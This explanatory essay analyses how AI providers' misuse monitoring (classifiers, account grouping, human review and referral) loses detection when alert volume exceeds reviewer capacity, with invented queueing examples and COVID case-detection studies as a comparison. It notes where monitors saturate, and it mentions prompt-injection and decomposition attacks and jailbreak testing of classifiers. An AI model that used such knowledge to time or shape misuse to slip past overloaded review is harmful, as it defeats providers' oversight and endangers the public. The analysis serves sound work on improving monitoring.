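# How AI misuse monitoring degrades when incident volume overwhelms it

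## How AI companies watch for misuse and where a surge puts pressure on them

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) defines AI misuse as the use of an AI system for harm against its developers' intentions. Misuse monitoring is the process by which an AI provider detects, reviews, acts on and refers such use. Automated programs screen the traffic first, people review the small part that the programs flag, and a still smaller part goes to the police or another outside body. Each stage has limited capacity, so if misuse grows faster than that capacity can, the process may catch a smaller share of it.

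### One case, from the classifier to the authorities

In May 2026, an automated filter at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, blocked a request for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. The researchers would look for mutations that help the virus spread and escape the immune system, build them into infectious clones and select for virulence in live animals. Such work can help with vaccine design but can also make the virus more dangerous. Anthropic's September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes the case from the first block to its aftermath.

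The filter was a classifier, a model that judges whether an exchange falls into a forbidden category. Anthropic's classifiers are versions of Claude, and several can run on the same conversation at once. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), they must process trillions of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) while adding little computation and interfering little with harmless content. Compute is therefore the limit, though a fairly soft one, since a provider that finds machines to serve more traffic can usually find some to check it. The pressure mainly affects how large and careful a classifier the provider can run on all traffic.

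A company can learn little about a sender from one blocked request, so the next stage groups exchanges by account and accounts by campaign. Some misuse is visible only after this grouping. Anthropic found a network of dating apps that promised users everyone on the service was human. In two weeks, more than 4,700 AI personas on the apps talked with at least 25,000 people, and each exchange looked like ordinary role-play. A single operator in Bangladesh spread a fake-news pipeline over 29 accounts.

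*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes one way to do the grouping. A language model condenses each interaction, which may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, into a few hundred. Hundreds of these summaries fit into one prompt, and the model uses them to summarize what the account as a whole is doing, assign it a tier of harm and cite the supporting interactions. A reviewer reads the account summary, then checks the cited interactions and a random sample. The method can catch a click farm (a scheme that fakes clicks on advertisements), where each click is innocent on its own.

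Compute limits this stage too, as does the availability of stored data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives the need for stored data as the reason the company began keeping data for 30 days with its model Fable 5. Some customers have zero-data-retention contracts, under which the provider keeps no prompts or answers. The existing safety checks for these customers judge each interaction on its own, as OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains. The people behind the chikungunya request belonged to a platform that used a zero-data-retention service to hide its content.

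Human review comes next, and it is limited by the number of reviewers. The classifier had blocked every exchange connected with the chikungunya request, but Anthropic's investigators still took it up because the applicants meant to do the work at a military research institute. They found a platform that served dozens of life-science researchers, tunneled its traffic through the United States to get around regional blocks, and later sent biology questions to more permissive models. None of this appeared in the blocked text. An overloaded team might well have closed the alert as already dealt with.

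Reviewers also depend on automated classifiers to flag traffic for them. Sumers and colleagues write that having people read unflagged traffic raises privacy problems and is impractical at the scale of modern AI services. At OpenAI, trained staff dismiss, deprioritize or escalate what the detectors flag, and according to *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company investigates only a "limited subset" of cases in depth. Under the scheme that Anthropic announced for business customers in September 2026, flags can go straight to the customer's own staff without review at Anthropic, in which case Anthropic no longer controls how many people review them.

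The provider then acts. A refusal takes almost no effort, because the classifier triggers it. A ban also takes little effort at first, but banned users can appeal, and someone has to decide the appeals. Banned users may also come back. Anthropic banned all the accounts tied to the chikungunya platform and helped partners take down its relay networks. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was developing the platform from new subscriptions under new identities. Each time a banned user returns, classifiers and investigators have to find them again.

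The last stage is referral, when the provider reports misuse to an outside body. Anthropic shared its findings on the platform with government authorities and the other AI companies affected. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others, and both companies report child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearinghouse for such reports. The outside body's capacity sets the limit at this stage, and the provider cannot raise it by hiring more of its own staff.

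### The basic terms in one example

Suppose a provider handles 100,000 conversations a day, 100 of which are misuse. Its classifier flags 80 of those 100, so its *classifier sensitivity*, the share of true misuse that it flags whatever happens to the flag afterwards, is 80%. It also flags 320 harmless conversations, which are *false positives*. Reviewers therefore receive 400 *alerts*, items that an automated detector has marked for review. The *precision* of the alerts, the share that are true misuse, is 80 in 400, or 20%.

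The 400 items are the day's *load*. The reviewers' *review capacity*, the number of items they can examine in a day at the required depth, is also 400. If they judge every item correctly, they confirm 80 cases. *Ascertainment*, a term from epidemiology, is the share of all true cases that the whole system confirms, which on this day is also 80%.

If misuse rises to 600 cases a day while ordinary use stays the same, the classifier still flags 80% of them, or 480. With the 320 false positives, that makes 800 alerts, twice the 400 that reviewers can handle. If reviewers pick alerts at random, they confirm 240 cases, and ascertainment drops to 40%. The classifier works as well as before and would get the same score on a test of sample prompts. Confirmed cases have also tripled, from 80 to 240, which looks like success on a chart of enforcement.

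The 400 alerts left over are the *backlog*. If reviewers get to them next week, any incidents they find are counted late rather than missed. The time between an incident and its appearance in the count that decision-makers see is the *reporting delay*. Reviewers can sort alerts by urgency to decide which to review first, later or never (*triage*), or deliberately leave low-value alerts unprocessed so that they can handle the rest (*shedding*). A provider has *surge capacity* if it can keep detection at an acceptable level when load rises far above normal.

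All of this assumes agreement on what counts as misuse, which is contested in practice. Anthropic describes two research programs on venoms and toxins that its biological classifier largely did not impede. This was by design, because the classifier is meant to keep novices away from known weapons, and the researchers were experts working on new compounds that could become medicines or poisons. Whether such cases count as misses depends on whether they are misuse, so any figure for sensitivity or ascertainment needs an accompanying definition of misuse.

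### Four kinds of surge

A queue can reach 800 items because misuse has increased, but growth in ordinary use can have the same effect. If the number of harmless conversations rises to 2.25 times its previous level and the false positive rate stays the same, the classifier produces 720 false positives alongside the same 80 true alerts.

A provider can also cause the surge itself by changing the detector. Suppose engineers lower the classifier's threshold so that it flags 90 of the 100 true cases and also produces 710 false positives. The classifier is now more sensitive, but reviewers can check only half of the 800 alerts, so they confirm 45 true cases instead of the previous 80.

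The remaining source is outside reports. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists user reports and external notices alongside automated detection, and Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes the same two channels. Outside reports can be valuable. A tip from the research group INPACT and its project All Eyes on Wagner led Anthropic to a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic. But these reports also take up reviewers' time. In the table, 400 outside reports arrive on an otherwise normal day, and 10 of them concern misuse that the classifier missed.

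| Situation | True misuse | Items to review | True cases among them | Classifier sensitivity | Cases confirmed | Ascertainment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 100 | 400 | 80 | 80% | 80 | 80% |
| More misuse | 600 | 800 | 480 | 80% | 240 | 40% |
| More ordinary use | 100 | 800 | 80 | 80% | 40 | 40% |
| Changed detector | 100 | 800 | 90 | 90% | 45 | 45% |
| More outside reports | 100 | 800 | 90 | 80% | 45 | 45% |

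The numbers are invented, and they assume that reviewers pick cases at random and never clear the backlog. Still, they show why a manager who sees only the length of the queue cannot tell whether a bad threshold or a real wave of misuse made it grow. Restoring the old threshold can take just an afternoon, but a real wave of misuse calls for more review.

Published enforcement counts have the same ambiguity. Anthropic (2025) reported on its Transparency Hub that it banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025. Its January 2026 update gives 1.45 million for the second half, and its July 2026 update gives 11.4 million for the first half of 2026, almost eight times as many. This rise does not necessarily mean that misuse grew as much. The two later pages count breaches of the terms of service and of the rules on supported regions, which the first page does not mention. One operator can also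 account for thousands of bans. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, reached Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, by Anthropic's count.

In each half of 2025, the number of bans Anthropic overturned was about 3% of the number of appeals it received (1,000 against 35,000, then 1,700 against 52,000). In the first half of 2026, it was nearly 11% (42,000 against 398,000). Less precise detection could explain the increase, but so could a more lenient appeals process, and these counts aren't enough to distinguish the two.

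Figures for child abuse material are a little more informative because the July update breaks them down by detector. In early 2025 Anthropic described only hash matching, which compares an uploaded image's digital fingerprint with those of known material, and it reported 613 pieces of content to NCMEC. A year later it made 15,079 reports, including 12,614 from hash matching and 2,018 from a new classifier for previously unknown material. An exact growth rate can't be calculated because the unit changed from pieces to reports, but the new classifier can explain only a small part of the rise. The rest could come from more abuse, more users or a larger database of fingerprints.

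### A claim that evidence could refute

The worry about overload can be stated as a testable claim that the system confirms a smaller share of misuse cases as true misuse rises. This share, called ascertainment, is *C*/*M*, where *M* is the number of true cases in a period and *C* is the number that the system confirms within a fixed time. Ascertainment falls whenever *C* grows proportionally more slowly than *M*, so the claim can hold even if *C* rises.

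A period in which true misuse multiplied while the confirmed share held steady or rose would be evidence against this. Such a period is quite possible, because a provider may have spare reviewers. Precision also rises in a surge of real misuse (from 20% to 60% in the example), so reviewers find more misuse per hour. Large campaigns may be easier to find than small ones because they leave more traces, and a single finding can deal with thousands of accounts. Anthropic says it tries to attribute the accounts of a proxy network to one organization instead of banning them one by one. If a few big operators cause most of a surge, grouping their accounts this way could raise the confirmed share.

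Neither a rising number of bans nor a steady classifier score would be evidence against the claim, since *C* can triple while the share of misuse caught halves, and the classifier score covers only the first stage. A fall in ascertainment would not be enough to show overload, because attackers may change their methods during a surge so that the classifier flags a smaller share of misuse. Hiring reviewers would do little to fix that. The case for overload is strongest when classifier sensitivity holds steady, the backlog grows and ascertainment drops.

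### What the companies publish

Testing the claim requires an estimate of *M*, but the public record mostly contains selected parts of *C*. Anthropic's September report is among the richest examples. It covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyber operations, fraud and biological misuse. The company says the cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones. A case appears in such a report only if someone found it and then judged it interesting. Anthropic also analyzed a larger sample, 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The same objection partly applies, because the sample includes only accounts that were detected. Databases built from news coverage don't provide the missing estimate either. The AI Incident Database, the most comprehensive collection of its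 kind, overrepresents events that attract attention, as Hoffmann points out.

The September report contains some evidence of misses and delays. An attacker used one stolen access key for roughly three weeks, and a politically motivated hacker ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys. The users of the chikungunya platform kept reaching Claude through zero-retention partners after the bans. These cases show that serious misuse can go on for weeks, but not how often it does or whether it lasts longer when reviewers are busy.

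The report's closest approach to a systematic count is a sweep of 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions. The sweep found roughly 35 distinct research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science and some with notable dual-use potential. Anthropic does not say how many of those with dual-use potential its normal monitoring had already flagged. Collecting that number in both quiet and busy months would be a start on measuring ascertainment, the share of misuse that monitoring detects.

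## Calculating when a monitoring system runs out of capacity

A provider can calculate when its reviewers will fall behind from its own records of how many alerts arrive, how long each one takes to review and how many hours the reviewers work. This is easier than working out how much misuse the monitoring missed, which nobody outside the AI companies can do.

*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) combines these quantities in one inequality. Let *V* be the number of items that need review in a period, *L* the reviewer time each item needs at the required depth, and *C* the reviewer time available in the period. Reviewers can review every item at the required depth only if *V* × *L* ≤ *C*. The coverage ratio, *C*/(*VL*), is the time they have divided by the time they need. At 1 or above, they can keep up. At 0.5, they must skip half the items, spend half as long on each, or do some of both.

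Either way, review becomes less likely to catch any given bad item. If a fraction *p* of the *V* items are bad and review catches each bad item with probability *d*, then *Vpd* bad items get caught and *Vp*(1 − *d*) get through. Only the caught items show up in the institution's records.

Naito writes about patent offices, courts and scientific peer review, where generative AI lets people submit far more than they used to. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November. The paper contains no measurements of review under overload, and Naito calls the inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis. The best support for it is an earlier study of patent examiners. When a promotion cut the hours an examiner had for each application, the examiner searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. This is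 evidence that reviewers with less time check each item less thoroughly, but not that they skip items.

A patent office has to examine every application, whereas an AI provider chooses what goes to review by setting its classifier's threshold. Human reviewers could hardly check everything at large scale. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites figures for Facebook of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer per month. In misuse monitoring, *V* is therefore the number of alerts, and a provider can always push the coverage ratio above 1 by flagging less. A high ratio means only that reviewers are keeping up with the alerts. Calculating ascertainment, the share of all misuse that the system confirms, also requires multiplying by classifier sensitivity.

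### One provider under four loads

Suppose that a million accounts use a service each day and 100 of them misuse it. The classifier flags 80% of the misusers and 0.1% of everyone else, which makes 80 true alerts and about 1,000 false positives. An alert takes six minutes to review. Five reviewers are on duty around the clock, so they supply 120 hours a day, enough for 1,200 alerts. They take alerts in random order and always judge correctly. (All of these numbers are invented.)

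On a normal day the 1,080 alerts take 108 hours to review, and the coverage ratio is 120/108, or 1.11. The reviewers review every alert and catch 80 of the 100 misusers.

If misuse rises tenfold and ordinary use stays the same, the system produces 1,800 alerts. The reviewers can check two thirds of them and catch about 533 of 1,000 misusers. If ordinary use rises tenfold instead, the same 80 true alerts are mixed in with 10,000 false positives, and the reviewers catch about 10 of 100 misusers. If both rise tenfold, they catch about 89 of 1,000.

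| Situation | Misusers | Alerts | Hours needed | Coverage ratio | Misusers caught | Ascertainment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 100 | 1,080 | 108 | 1.11 | 80 | 80% |
| Misuse up tenfold | 1,000 | 1,800 | 180 | 0.67 | 533 | 53% |
| Ordinary use up tenfold | 100 | 10,080 | 1,008 | 0.12 | 10 | 10% |
| Both up tenfold | 1,000 | 10,800 | 1,080 | 0.11 | 89 | 9% |

When misuse and ordinary use both rise tenfold, a manager who tracks confirmed cases sees them rise only from 80 to 89. Once there are more alerts than reviewers can handle, the number of confirmed cases equals review capacity times precision. Precision does not change if misuse and ordinary use grow by the same factor. It is 80/1,080, or 7.4%, before and after the increase, and 7.4% of the review capacity of 1,200 is 89. A hundredfold rise in both would also give 89.

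A surge of misuse alone does less damage because it raises precision, in this example from 7% to 44%, and reviewers catch almost seven times as many cases. They can never catch more than 1,200 a day, however, because at that point every alert they open is a true one.

A system with *M* misusers, *N* other accounts, sensitivity *s* and false positive rate *f* produces *sM* + *fN* alerts, and the reviewers fall behind when this exceeds their capacity of 1,200. Misuse can grow to 2.5 times its normal level before that happens, but ordinary use can grow by only 12%, because false positives already make up 93% of the queue. A popular new feature could therefore hurt detection more than a doubling of misuse, after which the reviewers could still handle every alert.

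Reviewers who fall behind could also work faster. With 1,800 alerts and 120 hours, they could give each alert four minutes instead of six. This would catch more misusers than skipping a third of the alerts if, at four minutes, reviewers still recognized more than two thirds of the misusers they saw. With 10,800 alerts they would have 40 seconds for each, which is probably too little time to judge an account's history. How much accuracy people lose under pressure has to be measured, but in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) models a reviewer who tires as cases pile up and finds that sending this reviewer every case lets more danger through than sending a selection.

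### Setting the review budget on harmless traffic

An operator has to choose the classifier's threshold before knowing how much misuse will occur. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) cap the share of harmless traffic that a monitor may flag at α, then look for the monitor and threshold that catch the most misuse within that limit.

Their benchmark applies this to about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work. Some contain decomposition attacks, in which a user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking requests. Others contain prompt injections, in which someone plants instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. Each monitor may flag at most 10% of the harmless transcripts.

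One reason to define the budget this way is that an operator can measure it in advance. The monitor's scores on harmless traffic are enough to set the threshold, and the resulting flag rate stays the same however much misuse there is. Precision, however, changes with the amount of misuse. The example classifier's precision is 7% on a normal day and 44% in a misuse surge, and it would be 99.9% on a test set that is half misuse. For this reason, Pramod and colleagues also reject the F1 score, a common measure that combines precision with the share of misuse caught. Benchmarks contain far more misuse than real traffic does, so a benchmark F1 score does little to predict performance in use.

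The budget is also meant to protect the reviewers. Pramod and colleagues argue that review capacity determines α in practice. Because misuse is rare, nearly everything in the queue is harmless, so a limit on harmless flags works as a limit on all flags.

That holds on the normal day in the example, when 1,000 of 1,080 alerts are false. It fails in the misuse surge, when 800 of 1,800 alerts are true, so the classifier stays exactly within its budget for harmless traffic while the queue runs 50% over capacity. If ordinary use surges instead, ten times the traffic produces ten times the false positives without exceeding the budget, because α is a rate.

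An operator who wants room for a surge has to calculate how low the false positive rate must be during one. The highest rate that reviewers can handle is (*K* − *sM*)/*N*, where *K* is the number of alerts they can handle. This is 0.11% on a normal day, 0.04% if misuse rises tenfold, 0.011% if ordinary use rises tenfold, and 0.004% if both do. A stricter threshold would lower the false positive rate, but it usually lowers sensitivity too, so the operator would miss more misuse every day, even without a surge.

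The benchmark's 10% false positive rate is too high for a live system. Applied to a million accounts, it would produce 100,000 false positives a day, 83 times what the reviewers in the example can handle. But a small benchmark can't test much lower rates. The decomposition attacks have 583 harmless counterparts, and 0.1% of those is less than one transcript. Live systems flag a far smaller share of traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the classifiers Anthropic uses to block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers set several versions to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and the final version flagged 0.05% of live traffic over a month.

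Some monitors cannot keep the number of flags within a tight limit at any threshold. Most of the monitors that Pramod and colleagues tested give suspicion scores from 1 to 10, and if many harmless transcripts score 10, even the highest threshold flags them. One monitor, which read the whole conversation for harmful intent, flagged at least 63% of the harmless transcripts in the prompt injection tests at every threshold. An operator who plans to raise the threshold in an emergency should find out beforehand how much that would reduce the number of flags.

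Refused requests also add to the load. Pramod and colleagues built versions of the harmful transcripts in which the agent declines as soon as the task turns harmful. Even monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged 28% to 48% of these on most of the models tested. The benchmark counts such flags as false positives because no harm followed, but a provider may consider some of them useful. Anthropic's investigation of the chikungunya platform, for example, began with a request that its classifier had already blocked. Even so, a wave of failed attempts would take up reviewers' time.

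The threshold for human review can vary with the backlog. Lykouris and Weng point out that on social media platforms both the flow of posts and the number of reviewers fluctuate, so a fixed threshold overfills the queue at some hours and leaves reviewers short of useful work at others. Their algorithm sends a post to review only if the expected harm of trusting the automated verdict outweighs the delay that one more post would cause. It estimates this delay from the number of similar posts already waiting, so the threshold rises as the queue grows.

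They compare the resulting losses with those of an ideal policy that has the same capacity limits. Their rule's average excess loss grows no faster than the square root of the longest time a post stays in circulation. If the platform relies only on the AI, or sends everything to people, the loss can grow in direct proportion to that time. The proof assumes that human reviewers always see how harmful a post is, which is as generous as the assumption in the example.

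### Waiting times and backlogs

Reviewers can have enough hours in total and still be slow. Alerts arrive irregularly, and an idle half-hour at night does nothing for the rush at noon. The simplest queueing model assumes random arrivals and treats the whole team as one very fast reviewer whose review times also vary at random. The average time from an alert's arrival to the decision is then

1 / (service rate − arrival rate).

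With a service rate of 1,200 alerts a day and 1,080 arriving, the average time from an alert's arrival to the end of its review is 1/120 of a day, or 12 minutes. With 1,190 arriving, it is a tenth of a day, or 2.4 hours. About 10% more alerts make this time twelve times as long, although the coverage ratio is still just above 1. These figures treat the team as a single fast reviewer, but this simplification makes little difference. Five people working in parallel, at six minutes an alert, would take about 15 minutes on average in the first case and two and a half hours in the second. At 1,200 arrivals a day, the average never settles and the queue keeps growing.

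Bursts make this worse. One operator may switch on hundreds of accounts in an hour, and the gaps between alerts then vary much more than they would if alerts arrived at random. If the gaps vary three times as much, a standard approximation gives a wait of about 54 minutes before review starts on the normal day, instead of 11. A provider that sizes its team by the daily average will therefore be slow to review alerts when a campaign starts.

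How much a delay matters depends on the harm. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (2025), a study of content moderation, measures the harm from waiting by the views a post collects before anyone reviews it.

For an AI agent, the time can be much shorter. In the prompt injection transcripts of Pramod and colleagues, the harmful action comes a median of two messages after the agent's first harmful commitment, so a human decision twelve minutes later is too late to prevent it. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, attaches a deadline to every rule that sends an action to a person. The deadline reflects how long the action can still be undone, and the system blocks the action if the queue is too long to meet the deadline.

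When more alerts arrive than reviewers can handle, the averages no longer apply, and the backlog can be calculated by subtraction. In Naito's version, tomorrow's backlog is today's backlog plus new alerts minus capacity, and never less than zero. The tenfold misuse surge adds 600 alerts a day to the backlog, so 6,000 are waiting after ten days. When the load falls back to 1,080 a day, reviewers can clear only 120 alerts a day from the backlog, so clearing it takes 50 days. To clear it in ten, they would need to handle 1,680 alerts a day, 40% more than their capacity.

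Of the 10,000 misusers active during the surge, reviewers caught about 5,300 while it lasted, the classifier never flagged 2,000, and about 2,700 have alerts among the 6,000 still waiting for review. Ascertainment, the share of misusers caught, is therefore 53% if measured when the surge ends and 80% if measured two months later. The later figure includes some accounts that stayed active for weeks before reviewers caught them.

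The order in which reviewers take alerts determines how long each one waits. If they take the oldest first, an alert that arrives at the end of the surge waits about five days, because the backlog is 6,000 and they handle 1,200 a day. If they take the newest first, new alerts get a prompt decision, but some of the old ones wait for almost two months. The backlog takes 50 days to clear either way.

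After ten days of the surge in ordinary use, 88,800 alerts would be waiting, and reviewers would need two years at normal load to clear them. Fewer than 1% of these alerts would be true. Reviewers would spend more than twelve hours on this backlog for each misuser they found, compared with about 80 minutes on a normal day, so the provider would do better to discard most of it.

Workload can also keep growing instead of surging and falling back. Naito proves that if the work grows by a fixed percentage each year while capacity grows by a fixed amount, the work eventually exceeds capacity, however large the initial margin. With constant capacity, the time until then is ln(*r*)/ln(1 + *g*), where *r* is the coverage ratio at the start and *g* is the yearly growth rate. The provider in the example starts at 1.11, so growth of 30% a year would use up its margin in about five months. Doubling the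 number of reviewers would delay this by 2.6 years, or by one year if the number of alerts doubled every year.

Naito concludes that slowing the growth of the work helps more than adding reviewers. This assumes that capacity grows by a fixed amount, which suits a patent office better than a company whose income rises with use. A provider could hire in proportion to its traffic, and by Naito's mathematics the work would then overtake capacity only if it grew at a faster rate than the staff.

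### When a surge does not lower the share caught

All of these losses are calculated on the assumption that reviewer time is fixed, that each alert takes a separate six minutes to review, and that reviewers choose alerts at random. If any of these assumptions is wrong, misuse can surge without lowering ascertainment.

Reviewer time doesn't limit capacity if every stage is automated and grows with the traffic. The blocking system that Cunningham and colleagues describe comes close to this. A linear probe, which does a small calculation on the model's own internal activity, checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The system then uses both scores to decide whether to block, without waiting for a person to act. It needs 3.5% of the computation that Anthropic's previous classifiers used. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a chip for running language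 models, those earlier classifiers added 23.7% overhead to running the model. Anthropic puts the new system's overhead at roughly 1%.

If traffic grows tenfold, the provider needs ten times as much computation for its classifiers, but it also needs ten times as much to answer the requests. A surge in misuse alone adds little to the classifiers' load. If misuse rose from 0.01% to 0.1% of traffic and the probe passed all of it to the larger classifier, that classifier's share of traffic would rise from 5.5% to about 5.6%.

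Google has a similar design for its Gemini models. Its probe passes about 8% of traffic to a larger model, and *Exstill* reports that the pair does better than the larger model alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to a 2001 system for detecting objects in images, in which a first layer that needed little computation threw out most of the negatives. By contrast, OpenAI checks all tool use by its Astra model for misaligned behavior and, according to *Exstill*, describes the computing cost as significant.

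Automated blocking can miss more during a surge even when it has enough capacity. Hired testers made about 198,000 attempts to get past Anthropic's final system and found one serious weakness. More attackers would make more attempts, and one who found a weakness could share it with the rest. People also still have to investigate the blocked attempts.

Reviewers also keep up if a surge consists of near-identical cases that they can judge together. Suppose the 900 extra misusers in the example all belong to one campaign. The classifier flags 720 of them, which would take 72 hours to review one by one. The reviewers have 12 hours to spare on a normal day. If they recognize the campaign and deal with it as a whole within those 12 hours, they catch all 800 flagged misusers, and ascertainment stays at 80%.

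This is plausible for some real surges, since a single operator such as Moonshot can be behind thousands of accounts. Security teams do something similar on a smaller scale. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) describes a system in which an analyst opens all alerts about one person or machine within 24 hours as a single file. Grouping works equally well on false positives, for example when a harmless prompt goes viral and sets off the classifier on thousands of accounts. It works less well against an operator who deliberately makes the accounts look different, and a wrong judgment about a group can get hundreds of innocent users banned at once.

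Ranking alerts can keep the share of misusers caught from falling much, even when the queue is too long to finish. With perfect ranking, the reviewers in the example would reach every true alert until misuse had grown fifteenfold, however many false positives there were. Perfect ranking would make the reviewers unnecessary, but a good ranking is enough. Suppose a score puts 90% of the true alerts and 4% of the false ones in a top group. If misuse and ordinary use both grow tenfold, this group holds 1,120 alerts, which the reviewers can finish in a day. They catch about 720 of 1,000 misusers, compared with 89 if they review alerts in random order.

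A score that good may not exist, particularly for new kinds of misuse. Canale simulated security monitoring at a large technology company, where software ranked the alerts and analysts could handle ten false positives a day. When the simulated company grew tenfold, the share of attacks found within that limit fell by half.

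## What happens to case detection at the peak of an epidemic

AI companies' public reports do not show what share of misuse they catch in busy and quiet months, but researchers have estimated comparable figures for infections. Health authorities had limited capacity to find cases during the COVID-19 pandemic, and studies in several countries estimated how the share of infections detected changed as waves rose and fell. Although these estimates concern a virus, they describe real detection systems under load.

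### How Czech researchers estimated what the authorities missed

To estimate ascertainment, the share of infections that are detected, researchers need a group of infected people who are found even when routine testing misses them. In *Using real-time ascertainment rate estimate from infection and hospitalization dataset* (2023), Přibylová, Eclerová and colleagues used hospital patients, because Czech hospitals tested almost everyone who arrived with severe respiratory problems. If a patient first tested positive on arrival, testing and contact tracing outside the hospital had missed that infection.

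The researchers combined hospital and laboratory records with Bayes' formula, in which the vertical bar means "given that the person was":

P(detected) = P(detected | hospitalised) × P(hospitalised) / P(hospitalised | detected)

P(detected) is the ascertainment. P(detected | hospitalised) is the share of hospitalised patients who had tested positive before admission, and P(hospitalised | detected) is the share of people with a positive test who later went to hospital. Both are calculated from the records as averages over seven or 14 days. P(hospitalised) is the chance that any infected person, detected or not, is hospitalised, and it has to come from another source.

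Suppose 10,000 people catch the virus and 200 of them, or 2%, go to hospital. Testing outside hospitals finds 2,500 of the 10,000, including 100 of the 200 patients. Half the patients had tested positive before admission, and 4% of the detected people went to hospital. The formula gives 0.5 × 0.02 / 0.04, or 25%, which matches the 2,500 infections detected out of 10,000.

In a wave four times as large, 800 people go to hospital. If testing finds 6,000 cases, including 320 of the 800 patients, the formula gives a detection rate of 0.4 × 0.02 / 0.053, or 15%. Reported cases have more than doubled, but the share detected has dropped from 25% to 15%.

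The patients who had already tested positive appear in both the top and the bottom of the fraction, so they cancel out. This leaves the number of detected people divided by the number of hospital patients, times P(hospitalised). The method therefore assumes that each hospital patient represents a fixed number of infections, and any error in that number directly affects the result.

Přibylová and colleagues set P(hospitalised) at 1 in 50 and checked it in several ways. About 22% of Czech hospital patients died in autumn 2020, so 1 in 50 implies that 0.44% of infected people died. This is close to the 0.5% of known cases who died in South Korea and other countries that traced contacts thoroughly. In December 2020, 5% of people in nationwide screening tested positive, which suggests about half a million active infections. The authorities knew of 120,000, or about a quarter, which is close to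 the formula's result. This check is only approximate because people who come forward for screening aren't a random sample.

The risk of hospitalisation also depends heavily on age, and was 12 times higher for Czechs over 65 than for younger people. If a wave mainly affected the young, few people would go to hospital, and assuming a fixed risk of 1 in 50 would make detection look better than it was. The estimate therefore used a risk adjusted each week to the share of over-65s among reported cases. This helps, but the age mix of reported cases depends on who gets tested.

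By this method, the authorities were detecting about 13% of infections in early April 2020. The detection rate jumped in July, when an outbreak in coal mines led to tests for the whole workforce. It then fell markedly in the second half of September, five to seven weeks before the second wave peaked on 4 November, and fell again during October and November.

Přibylová and colleagues attribute the September fall to overloaded tracing and testing. They explain the later falls more generally, saying that the capacity of the regional health authorities and their call centres grew more or less linearly while cases grew roughly exponentially. The invented numbers below show how quickly cases can outgrow capacity if infections double every week and tracers can handle 200 more cases each week than the week before.

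| Week | New infections | Cases tracers can handle | Largest share they can trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 1,000 | 100% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 100% |
| 2 | 2,000 | 1,400 | 70% |
| 3 | 4,000 | 1,600 | 40% |
| 4 | 8,000 | 1,800 | 23% |

Naito's result about fixed-percentage and fixed-amount growth applies here, over weeks instead of years. In week 1 the tracers are still keeping up, and a manager might conclude that hiring is going well.

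The Czech paper does not test the overload explanation against counts of tracers or calls. The formula can show that detection fell, but not why, and people may also have become less willing to get tested or name their contacts. Overload is still the most natural explanation, because detection fell as cases began to climb and fell further as they grew.

The researchers also tracked a simpler measure that needs no estimate of P(hospitalised): the share of new hospital patients whose infections nobody had detected before admission. From mid-September to mid-December 2020, this share had a correlation of 0.92 with the number of COVID-19 patients in intensive care 30 days later, and the Czech Republic added it to its national risk index. A correlation over a single wave is weak evidence that the share would predict the next wave, since almost anything that rises and falls with an epidemic will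 correlate with intensive care use. But the share is easy to collect and measures missed cases directly.

### A false turning point in Spain and missing cases in England

In Spain, overload also changed when the epidemic seemed to slow down. In *Joint Analysis of the Epidemic Evolution and Human Mobility*, Steinegger, Granell and colleagues (2023) used the dates when patients' symptoms began to estimate when they had caught the virus. From these estimates, they calculated the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. The number based on reported cases started to fall around 5 March 2020.

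This was surprising, because no restrictions were in force yet. Phone data from 13 million people showed no drop in travel until about 10 March, and contact tracing was too limited to have had much effect. In a model fitted to hospital admissions and deaths, which depend less on how many tests are available, the reproduction number started to fall on 10 March (95% interval 8 to 12 March). Madrid closed its schools on the same day.

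The paper concludes that the earlier slowdown in reported cases probably came from saturated testing. Infections were doubling about every two and a half days, so they roughly quadrupled between 5 and 10 March, when the case data already pointed to a slowdown. The share of infections detected had been rising from about 5%, but it dropped over those same days. It reached about 15% after a large expansion of testing in April. The delay between infection and report also grew, from 12 days early in the wave to 16 at its peak.

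The date of 10 March partly depends on the model's design. Steinegger and colleagues assumed that the reproduction number stayed flat, fell in a straight line until the lockdown, and then stayed flat again. The result held when they let the fall end later. Travel also dropped at the same time, which supports the result because they did not use the travel data to fit the model.

England had few tests at the start of its first wave. Until 18 May 2020, testing was mainly for healthcare staff and patients with an urgent clinical need. In *The local burden of disease during the first wave*, Nightingale, Abbott and colleagues (2022) estimated how many cases England would have confirmed if anyone with symptoms could have had a test from the start. They calculated the number of confirmed cases per death after testing opened up, and applied this ratio to deaths in the earlier weeks.

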